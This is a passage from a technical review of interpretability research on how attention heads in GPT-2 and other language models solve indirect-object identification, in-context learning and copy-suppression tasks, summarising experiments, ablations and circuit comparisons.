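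They also added the two directions from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads, and this also changed which name head 9.9 avoided. But the intact circuit carries the repetition signal at S2, whereas they added the directions at "Mary" or the first "John". The experiment therefore shows that the S-inhibition heads respond to these directions, but not that the normal signal has this form.

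Intervening on a few directions can mislead, as Makelov and colleagues had warned, because the effect may not come from the mechanism it seems to reveal. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the S-inhibition components, which they had found from the model's weights without training on the task, between pairs of nearly identical prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference and made the model choose the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the purpose did slightly better, removing 111.5% of the difference and changing 45.1% of the choices.

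The same components can also distinguish between more than two items. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then repeated the list with one object missing and asked the model to supply it. By setting three S-inhibition components to different values, they could steer head 9.9 to different places in the first list. Each place had its own region in the three-dimensional space of these values, but at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the values within the region for the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects, and to about 51% for eight, which is roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

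### Tracing why a head attends where it does

The same decomposition works for the QK circuit, where it splits an attention score into 64 terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \left(x_i^\top u_k\right) \sigma_k \left(v_k^\top x_j\right).$$

Franco and Crovella (2024) found in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that most of these terms cancel out. After they set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less, typically 20 or fewer remained, and often only two or three. The number remaining depends on what the head has to compare. Across 256 IOI prompts, the S-inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used about the same six directions. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one because it only has to recognise that two positions are adjacent. Duplicate-token head 3.0 has to compare whole tokens, so it used a broad set.

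To trace a circuit, the researchers measured how much each earlier head writes along the directions that a later head uses. They tested these connections by subtracting or doubling that part of the earlier head's output. These changes usually altered the length of the residual vector by less than 1%, yet subtracting generally lowered the logit difference and doubling raised it. But some subtractions at the input to name mover 9.6 improved the model's performance on the task, even though they reduced the head's attention to the correct name.

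Franco and Crovella (2025) turned this idea into a counterfactual test in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Their accompanying poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. The softmax makes this hard to calculate, so they used a linear substitute, the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others.

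ACC++, a successor method, uses the real attention weight instead of a substitute. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) treat every pairing of an earlier component with a single direction as a candidate signal. They rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average circuit from 205 components to 85, and most signals needed only one direction. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal from the texts that activate it most. For 63% of the 13,406 signals from GPT-2 small, the description fitted those texts significantly better than random ones.

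The circuits for GPT-2 small fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. The signals that reach head 9.9 at END point in roughly opposite directions in the two groups. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at END, and the match draws head 9.9's attention to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the circuit relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. This is compatible with the role Wang and colleagues describe for the S-inhibition heads, because with only two names, drawing attention to the second has much the same result as turning it away from the first.

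Methods like ACC++ trace what affects a head's attention, so each link ends at a query or a key. The induction heads, however, mainly affect the S-inhibition heads' values. ACC++ therefore describes the position signal after it has reached END, and provides no direct evidence about the step from head 5.5 to head 8.6.

### Whether "pointer" is the right word

These accounts agree that the signal distinguishes the two names by their place in the phrase, with little or no information about which names they are. The same distinction could appear at successive stages as the side of "and" that Kissane and colleagues found at S2, the line from first to second that Merullo and colleagues found in the S-inhibition heads, and the "second item in a parallel pair" feature. In "Jack and Kelly", the name after "and" is also the second item of the pair.

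The findings differ in how general the distinction is. A label for the side of "and" has only two values, so it could not separate eight objects in a list, whereas the S-inhibition components can. The induction heads may supply a coarse label that works for pairs, while longer lists may depend on information from elsewhere. Settling this would require following one signal from head 5.5 through an S-inhibition head to a name mover, which none of these studies did. The descriptions of the ACC++ features are also uncertain, because language models both wrote and judged them, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

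Wang and colleagues describe the induction heads' output as a pointer to S1, meaning that it gives the location of a piece of information instead of copying the information. The output does leave out the name, but it is closer to a label such as "the one after 'and'" than to a pointer in a computer program. A program's pointer holds an address, and a word's address changes when someone inserts text in front of it. The induction heads' signal survives such insertions and depends heavily on a conjunction, which an address would not reflect. A name mover can use this kind of label only if the names carry matching labels of their own, as "Kelly" does in the ACC++ trace.

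## Prompts in which both names are repeated

In an ordinary IOI prompt, only the wrong name repeats, so a circuit can find the right name by detecting repetition. The task is harder when the correct name repeats too. In "John and Mary went to the park. Mary was tired. John gave a ball to", excluding every repeated name leaves no name to predict. If induction heads and duplicate-token heads only marked repeated names for exclusion, the circuit would have no basis for favoring "Mary" over "John".

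### An extra mention of either name

Wang and colleagues built prompts that repeat both names by inserting a short sentence containing the correct name into their usual templates. They used five sentences, including "Mary was tired" and "Mary enjoyed being with a friend", all unrelated to the gift. As a control, they inserted the same sentences with the subject's name instead, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

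| Prompt | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the correct name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one at a logit difference of 3.55, but only 3.4 times as probable at 1.23. The drop depends on whose name the extra sentence repeats, and the control shows that adding a sentence does not in itself lower the logit difference.

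The position signal could explain both results. If it encodes whether a repeated name first appeared before or after "and", as Kissane and colleagues found, then the second "John" in the example above carries the label "before 'and'". A third "John" would carry the same label, so an S-inhibition head could attend to either one and bring the same information to END. The second "Mary" carries the opposite label. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, so the heads probably bring conflicting signals to END.

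A rough calculation shows how much conflict it would take. Suppose a share $p$ of the S-inhibition heads' signal comes from S2 and the rest from the second "Mary", where both the position signal and the token signal point the wrong way. The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to ordinary prompts then gives

$$\text{logit difference} \approx (2.31 + 0.99)\,(2p - 1),$$

which equals 1.23 when $p$ is about 0.69. A little under a third of the signal coming from the wrong name would therefore be enough. This assumes that the two contributions simply add up in proportion, which nobody has tested on these prompts.

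### Why "Mary" still usually wins

When both names are repeated, GPT-2 small still ranks the correct one higher in 76.6% of prompts. For one prompt in which the extra mention is "Mary was happy", its confidence in "Mary" is about 89%. The model therefore can't be strictly following the rule "drop every repeated name".

Wang and colleagues also describe the task as predicting whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. In ordinary IOI prompts, the two rules always agree. When both names are repeated, only the rule about the last clause gives an answer, and the model usually gives that answer.

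The circuit could follow this second rule without any new components. The duplicate-token heads and induction heads can mark each repeated name at its own position, and the attention of the S-inhibition heads would then determine which mark reaches END. If these heads attend more to S2 than to the second "Mary", the name movers will mostly avoid "John".

It is less clear what draws that attention to S2, and Wang and colleagues list this among the things they do not understand. S2 is nearer to END than the second "Mary" is, and it is also the subject of the clause the model has to complete. Their prompts do not separate these two properties.

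### A repeated name inside a place name

A more tightly controlled comparison puts either "Mary" or a neutral word such as "Cedar" in the gap in the prompt "Later, John and Mary went to ___ Park. John gave a drink to". Only that word changes, so any difference in the model's output must come from it.

Over 128 matched pairs of this kind, made from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names, "Mary" lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.23, about a tenth of the 2.32 that Wang and colleagues found. The average drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0024), but the effect varies a lot from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.84. Accuracy falls from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt.

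The duplicate-token heads detect the repetition. From the "Mary" in "Mary Park", they attend to the earlier "Mary" with an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57, roughly as strongly as they respond to the repeated subject. With a neutral word in the gap, the weight is 0.001 or less. The S-inhibition heads, however, mostly keep attending to S2. One does not shift at all, and two shift noticeably towards the extra "Mary" but still attend more to S2. A repeated name can therefore trigger the duplicate-token heads without losing much of its lead in the output.

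The wording of the prompts may explain why the two effects differ so much. In "Mary was tired. John gave a ball to", each repeated name opens a sentence and comes just before a verb. The second "Mary" closely resembles S2, so a head that attends to repeated subjects could easily attend to both. In "went to Mary Park", the extra "Mary" is part of a place name. GPT-2 cannot use "Park" when it processes "Mary", because its attention doesn't reach later words. But "went to" already shows that this "Mary" is not the subject of a new sentence, and that may be enough to make the S-inhibition heads attend more to S2.

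This explanation is still untested. Attention was measured on the matched pairs, but no heads were patched, so the results do not show which heads cause the drop of 0.23. Some of the drop may not depend on the S-inhibition heads. The negative heads shift their attention to the extra "Mary" much more than the name movers do, and since negative heads lower the score of names they attend to, this shift alone could reduce the lead of "Mary".

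The order of the names may also matter. In the circuits that Franco and colleagues traced, when the correct name comes second, as in both examples with "John and Mary", the model can recognise it as the second item in a pair. Repeating "Mary" later doesn't change that cue. When the correct name comes first, the model uses vaguer cues, which another parallel sentence might disturb more easily. This is a guess, because neither set of averages above separates the two orders.

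### Why the isolated circuit can beat the model

When the correct name occurs two or three times, the isolated IOI circuit gives a larger logit difference than the whole of GPT-2 small. This is possible because of the way researchers isolate a circuit.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe includes duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 only at the S2 position. At every other position, including the second "Mary", mean ablation replaces each head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. If no name repeats in those prompts, this removes any sign that "Mary" has occurred before.

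1. At the second "John", heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 work normally and mark the name as a repeat.
2. At the second "Mary", the ablation removes the corresponding signal.
3. The S-inhibition heads now find only one marked name, so they attend more to S2 than they would in the full model.
4. The name movers receive a clearer signal to avoid "John", and "Mary" gains a larger lead.

This effect is called S2 hacking. The full model has to handle two repeated names, whereas the isolated circuit gets a version of the prompt with one repetition largely erased. The circuit's higher score therefore gives little information about how the model handles both.

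Results on ordinary IOI prompts fit this explanation. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit consistently scored lower when the test ignored the token positions the circuit specifies. Evidently, confining heads to selected positions can remove activity that works against the correct answer, even when only one name repeats.

A circuit can also score higher than the full model if it leaves out heads that oppose the answer. According to *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), a model's output depends on a balance between heads that support the answer and heads that oppose it. Suppose the supporting heads add 5 to the logit difference and the opposing heads subtract 2, leaving 3. A circuit that keeps 4.5 of the support but only 0.5 of the opposition scores 4, or 133% of the model's result, although it reproduces neither part correctly.

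Miller and colleagues show that this dependence on the test remains even when the true mechanism is known. They studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program, not trained. It reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries information about position that is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input preserves that information, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Which circuit is correct depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

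The same question arises for the second "Mary". If handling it is part of the task, the circuit has to include the heads that process it. New circuits traced on prompts with both names repeated reuse all the heads of the original circuit and add only input connections. GPT-2 small therefore seems to handle the extra repetition with the same heads, and the original circuit diagram is mainly missing connections.

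### Do duplicate-token heads influence induction heads?

In later accounts of the circuit, duplicate-token heads also influence the queries of the induction heads, a connection missing from the original diagram. The layer order allows this, since duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 run before induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. The connection would also resemble the second route to induction that Olsson and colleagues described.

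Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched into the induction heads' queries at S2 on ordinary IOI prompts. They measured the logit difference, which is how strongly the model favors one name over the other, such as "Mary" over "John". An earlier head could change where an induction head attends without significantly changing that difference.

A different kind of measurement could pick up such a change. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* splits a head's output into its average value and its deviation from that average, and follows both parts through the later layers. At a target head $t$, the relevance of an earlier head $s$ is

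$$R(s,t) = \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1},$$

where $\beta_t$ is the part of the target's output that comes from the deviation, $\gamma_t$ is the rest, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A high score for head 3.0 would mean that it strongly influences what an induction head writes, even if the model's answer stays the same.

The score combines effects through queries, keys and values, so it does not identify the route. Head 3.0's output at S2 can affect the induction heads at that position through their query, or through the key and value there. The query is the likelier route because the induction heads attend mostly to S1+1, an earlier position that the output at S2 cannot affect.

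The score also ignores the direction of an influence, so a high value would not show that head 3.0 helps the model choose "Mary". An influence on the queries would still be consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings. In an ordinary prompt, the induction heads can already find S1+1 from the previous-token heads' record, so a further signal from head 3.0 may make little difference to the answer. It could matter more when both names repeat and "Mary" has a smaller lead. A test would need to patch head 3.0 into the induction heads' queries on both kinds of prompt and record both their attention to S1+1 and the logit difference.

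## The same induction heads in other tasks

In IOI sentences, induction heads help the model avoid a repeated name by signalling where that name first appeared. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether this role is specific to IOI by comparing it with a task called Colored Objects. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, because GPT-2 small does poorly on Colored Objects.

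A Colored Objects prompt describes three objects and asks for the color of one: "On the table, there is a green mug, a red pen, and a black bowl. What color is the pen?" A solved example with other objects comes first, which makes the model always reply with one of the three colors. It picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

### A signal for where to look

On IOI, GPT-2 Medium has the same kinds of heads as GPT-2 small, in different places. On Colored Objects, Merullo and colleagues found a similar sequence of steps:

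1. At the second "pen", duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 attend to the first "pen", and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the token after it, a comma.
2. At the colon where the answer begins, the content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 attend to the question, mainly to "pen" and "color", and carry over what earlier heads wrote there.
3. The name mover heads, which copy colors in this task, take that information into their queries. They attend to the three color words and copy the one they attend to most.

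The first step is the same as in IOI, but the repetition has the opposite effect. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, while here the content gatherers steer them towards the color of the repeated object. Whether a repetition makes the model more or less likely to predict a word therefore depends on which heads read the signal.

To check the second step, the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colors. The same intervention on randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking attention to only the word "color" did not lower accuracy, so the important information comes from the second "pen".

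When each circuit is built from the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, the two circuits contain 32 distinct heads in total and share 25 of them (78%). The shared heads include most of the induction heads, duplicate-token heads and name movers. Three S-inhibition heads and one negative head are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the other circuit.

The figure depends on the 2% threshold, and a shared head may do different things in the two tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that, in general, two tasks' circuits will both include a head even if the tasks use different features within it. The overlap may also shrink in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output, the two tasks share five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, though many of these heads still act as name movers. That comparison covers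 only heads that write to the output, so it doesn't show whether the larger models reuse their induction heads.

### Repairing the circuit with four heads

The S-inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colors, including the answer to the solved example. Patching them raised the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so they slightly hurt performance.

Merullo and colleagues asked what would happen if these heads behaved as they do in IOI. At the final colon, they forced S-inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 and negative head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colors. In the example above, each head would put half its attention on "green" and half on "black".

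| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes, but the researchers specified by hand which colors were wrong. With three candidates, marking two as wrong identifies the correct one. The 93.7% therefore does not measure what GPT-2 Medium could work out unaided.

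On the prompts the model already got right, adjusting the S-inhibition heads lowered the downstream name movers' attention to wrong colors by 8.7% on average and roughly tripled their contribution to the correct answer. The name movers therefore respond to the S-inhibition heads much as they do in IOI, even though the words are colors and the wrong ones need not be repeated. The researchers suspect that the model cannot produce this inhibition signal on its own because the content gatherers, in layers 11 to 13, identify the object too late for the S-inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 to use it.

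Head 19.1 is a negative head, so it lowers scores directly. In IOI, it attends only to the second mention of the repeated name (S2), and path patching ranks it as the most important head for the logit difference. The negative heads in GPT-2 small also attend to the correct name, which works against the answer. Head 19.1 gets its queries from a largely separate set of heads, including 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, which may explain why it attends to "John" while the name movers attend to "Mary". In Colored Objects, it is mostly inactive, with nearly all its attention on the first token of the prompt.

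### Completing a Python docstring

When completing Python docstrings, a small model with four layers and no MLPs, trained on text and Python code, uses an induction head to find a word that another head then looks up. A docstring is text that documents a function, and one common format lists the function's arguments in order, each after ":param". Suppose a definition contains the arguments "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has already covered "load" and "size". The next word after the third ":param" should be "files", and the model gets such cases right about 75% of the time.

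It could do this by counting lines or by ruling out names already used. To exclude these shortcuts, researchers added extra arguments to the definition, so that only the order of the names revealed the answer. The model still chose the right name in 56% of cases, against 17% by chance. Replacing activations with those from altered prompts led them to the following mechanism:

1. At the third ":param", induction head 1.4 attends to "size", which followed the previous ":param", and writes a record of "size" there.
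2. In the definition, head 1.4 also carries "size" forward to the comma after it, and head 2.0 carries it from the comma to "files". The position of "files" now holds a record that "size" came before.
3. At the third ":param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the two records, attend to "files" and copy it.

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 do something very like induction, except that the word they search for comes from head 1.4 instead of the current token. Head 1.4 does not determine the output itself, or the model would repeat "size".

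Both "load" and "size" followed a ":param", so head 1.4 could attend to either. It attends more to the more recent one. The position embeddings are apparently not the reason, since swapping those of the two words barely changed its attention. Swapping the attention pattern of head 0.4 at the two words made head 1.4 attend more to the other word. Head 0.4 attends less and less to the first token as the text gets longer, which gives later heads a rough measure of position.

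Head 1.4 also acts as an induction head in the docstring and as a loose previous-token head in the definition. In short test prompts that repeat a token with three random words in between, it follows the induction pattern if the repeated token is "param". If the repeated token is a comma, it attends to the last few tokens. For most ordinary words, it attends to the start of the text and does nothing useful, so a test on random tokens would probably give it a low induction score.

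The duplicate-token heads play a smaller part. Head 1.2 makes heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend less to names in the docstring, where they might copy "size". Head 0.5 looks like a duplicate-token head but mainly transforms the current token's own vector. Forcing it to attend only to the current token reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1.

With only the eight heads of the proposed circuit working, accuracy was 42%. Adding three more heads raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model's accuracy. The proposed circuit therefore explains much of the behaviour but leaves out some heads that matter.

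### Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in the greater-than circuit

The greater-than task allows a direct comparison for heads 5.5 and 6.9 because researchers traced both it and the original IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokenizer splits these years in two, so the model has to supply the last two digits, and any number above 32 makes sense. On average, GPT-2 small gives valid endings 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

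Patching in activations from sentences whose start year ended in "01" identified the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. When only the connections in this circuit received the original sentence, the gap was still 72.7 points.

The sentence contains an ordinary induction pattern, in which "17" is followed by "32" and later occurs again. Hanna and colleagues report that the circuit's heads attend from the final "17" to "32" and raise the logit of "32" above every other token, although they illustrate this with two heads from later layers, not with 5.5 or 6.9. "32" is not a valid answer, but the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 use it to raise the scores of larger numbers. MLP 8, which receives the output of 5.5 and 6.9, mostly passes information on to those MLPs.

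Two of the seven heads in the greater-than circuit, 5.5 and 6.9, are the main induction heads of the IOI circuit. This conflicts with a footnote in which Merullo and colleagues say that the two circuits have "essentially no overlap" in heads or behaviour. A fuller version of the greater-than circuit adds heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Head 0.1 is also a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit, but in the greater-than task it acts at "32", which has not occurred before, so it cannot be detecting a repeat there.

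The footnote describes the heads' behaviour more accurately. In IOI, heads 5.5 and 6.9 act at S2 and feed other attention heads, while in greater-than they act at the final position and feed MLPs. An appendix to the same paper also reports some overlap in GPT-2 Medium, where induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 contribute to greater-than, IOI and Colored Objects. These heads are three of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit.

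The tasks differ in what later components take from an induction head:

| Task | Token the induction head attends to | Correct answer | Main components that use its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "went", after the first "John" | "Mary" | S-inhibition heads |
| Colored Objects | the comma after the first "pen" | "red" | content gatherer heads |
| Docstring | "size", after the previous ":param" | "files" | heads 3.0 and 3.6 |
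| Greater-than | "32", after the first "17" | 33 or above | MLPs 8 to 11 |

Copying the attended token would give the wrong answer in every row. In the last two tasks, its identity still matters because it determines which argument or number comes next. Colored Objects probably resembles IOI in relying mainly on position, since the attended token is a comma, which carries no information about pens.

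Heads 5.5 and 6.9 may perform the same operation in IOI and greater-than, with later components using different parts of the result, or their output could change with the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, show that the same head can affect later components differently even when only the instruction changes. They gave five models statements about which points in a graph were connected, then asked either whether a two-step path existed or whether a direct connection did. In one model, switching from the two-step question to the direct one more than doubled one head's influence on a later head. They did not select these heads for induction, so the result shows only that finding the same head in two tasks does not establish that it plays the same role in both.

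Induction heads are also unused when the prompt contains nothing for them to match. To complete "The capital of France is", GPT-2 Medium reuses four of its name movers, but it finds "Paris" mainly through early MLPs at "France". The circuit that Merullo and colleagues describe for this task contains no induction heads.

### Learning a task from examples

A few-shot prompt gives the model several solved examples and then a new case. For instance, "grape shark: Foo" and "couch soldier: Bar" might come before the unsolved "fig panda:". Both labels follow a colon, so an exact match on the colon doesn't determine which one to copy. The model has to detect that fruits paired with animals get "Foo".

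Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether induction heads help with tasks of this kind. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching on random tokens and mean-ablated the highest-scoring ones. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. Separately, they left the heads intact but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same kind as the current one, such as a label after an earlier colon.

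One task was to recognise letter sequences of the form "X H X H". With ten examples and two possible labels, accuracy was as follows:

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 3% of heads by prefix matching removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Induction pattern blocked in those heads | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Random 3% of heads removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Removing the top heads reduced Llama-3-8B's performance to close to chance. Blocking their induction pattern did nearly as much damage as removing them in Llama-3-8B, and more in InternLM2-20B. Results were similar on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to separate subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads cut the benefit of the examples by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%.

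However, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B improved performance on letter-pattern tasks of the same kind. Three is far fewer than 3% of the model's heads, and a few induction heads may push the model towards repeating the wrong label.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the antonym". To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, which makes the task unrecognisable. They then replaced the output of one head $a$ with $\bar a$, its average on intact prompts for that task, and measured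 how far this restored the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$.

Few of the strongest induction heads are also among the strongest function-vector heads. Seven of the models have no head in the top 2% for both scores, and in the others the two groups overlap by 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated, and function-vector heads typically score higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing induction heads can therefore also remove part of the function-vector mechanism.

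To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and did the reverse when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. Without this control, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found.

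The two sets of measurements agree where the methods are similar. Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by prefix matching alone, and some of those heads may also have carried information about the task. Blocking the induction pattern does not rule this out, because a function-vector head also has to read the examples, and it may do so by attending to the labels after earlier colons.

Tasks also differ in how much the model can copy from the prompt. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing outside the prompt, so the model must learn from the examples which label goes with which category, and the correct label is always there to copy. In an antonym task, the answer usually isn't in the prompt. Copying matters most when the answer is the next item in an earlier sequence. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to recall lists in order. Removing 50 induction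 heads lowered the probability of moving on to the next item from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

The apparent importance of induction heads also depends on how researchers measure learning from context. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Using this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. Repeating earlier phrases helps a model predict later tokens in a document, regardless of what it can learn from solved examples.

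The two kinds of head may also be related. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them as their function-vector scores rose, while no head showed the reverse change. They suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that seem to combine the two. When every sum in a prompt is one too high, such as "2+2=5", these heads use an induction-like structure to write the instruction to add one at the next equals sign, rather than a number from an earlier line.

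The balance between the two mechanisms also depends on how a model is built. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the controlled ablations on three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. In all three, function-vector heads again mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance. But the two models that reused layers, one by duplicating them during training and the other by running the same block twice, relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. In the model with duplicated layers, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in its original four layers.

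## Copy suppression: heads that lower the score of a copied token

Induction heads and name movers raise the score of a token that already appears in the text. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of the correct answer, "Mary". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that head 10.7 mostly follows a general rule on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. This improves the model's predictions on average, although it hurts them on the IOI task.

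### "All's fair in love and ..."

The next word should be "war", but the earlier layers of GPT-2 small lean towards repeating "love". Copy suppression works against this in three steps:

1. At "and", components before layer 10 raise the score of "love", which appears one token back.
2. Head 10.7, also at "and", forms its query partly from this prediction. The query matches the key at "love", so the head attends there.
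3. The head's OV circuit adds a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Without head 10.7, the model completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" again, as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing (2023) show in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a companion post to the paper.

The head can make "war" more likely without writing anything about it, by lowering the logit of "love". This works because the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose "love" and "war" were the only candidates, with logits of 4 and 3. "War" would then have a probability of 27%, and lowering the logit of "love" by 3 would raise that to 88%.

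To see how common this is, the researchers took a sample of web text and selected the 5% of predictions where removing the head raised the loss most. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token.) These predictions account for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, all three steps were visible: a token from the text was among the ten most likely predictions before layer 10, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" continues with "passwords", and the head lowers the score of a third "Adobe".

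### What the weights of head 10.7 show

These examples come from the predictions where the head is most useful, so they say little about the rest of its behaviour. The weights allow a broader check, because researchers can test every token in the vocabulary without choosing any text. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues calculated

$$W_U\, W_{OV}^{10.7}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_E$ holds the starting vectors of all tokens, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The result is a table with a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens. The column for "love" lists how much the head raises or lowers every token's logit when it attends to "love".

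For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own entry is among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about one token in 5,000 by chance. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "the" and "their".

The calculation uses the output of the first MLP layer (MLP 0) because, by layer 10, a token's starting vector poorly reflects how the model represents that token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, and earlier circuit studies had found that later heads often identify a token by the output of MLP 0. McDougall and colleagues call this output the effective embedding and calculate it with attention switched off, so that it depends only on the token itself. When they subtracted the starting vectors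 from the residual stream just after MLP 0, the model's average loss on 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers evidently make little use of those vectors.

For the QK circuit, the corresponding table is

$$W_U\, W_{QK}^{10.7}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Each row stands for a token the model is predicting, and each column for a token the head could attend to. If the head attends to the predicted token, the largest entry in each row should be in the column for the same token, so the row for "love" should peak in the column for "love". This is true of 95.72% of rows.

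That figure alone has a simpler explanation. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so the vector for predicting "love" is also the starting vector of "love". A head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token could therefore produce a similar table. At "and", however, such a head would match an earlier "and" rather than "love".

The researchers tested this by using effective embeddings for the queries as well as the keys, so that the queries represented the current token in the form that layer 10 receives. Tokens then matched themselves far less well. In duplicate-token head 3.0, which attends to copies of the current token, they matched much better when both sides used effective embeddings. Head 10.7 therefore attends to tokens that the model is about to predict.

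### Removing everything except copy suppression

The tables describe an idealised head that receives one clean prediction and attends to one clean token. To measure how much of the real head's behaviour this covers, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. It has two parts:

- The QK part keeps what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranks as the likeliest predictions at the current position. It replaces the contribution of every other token with its average.
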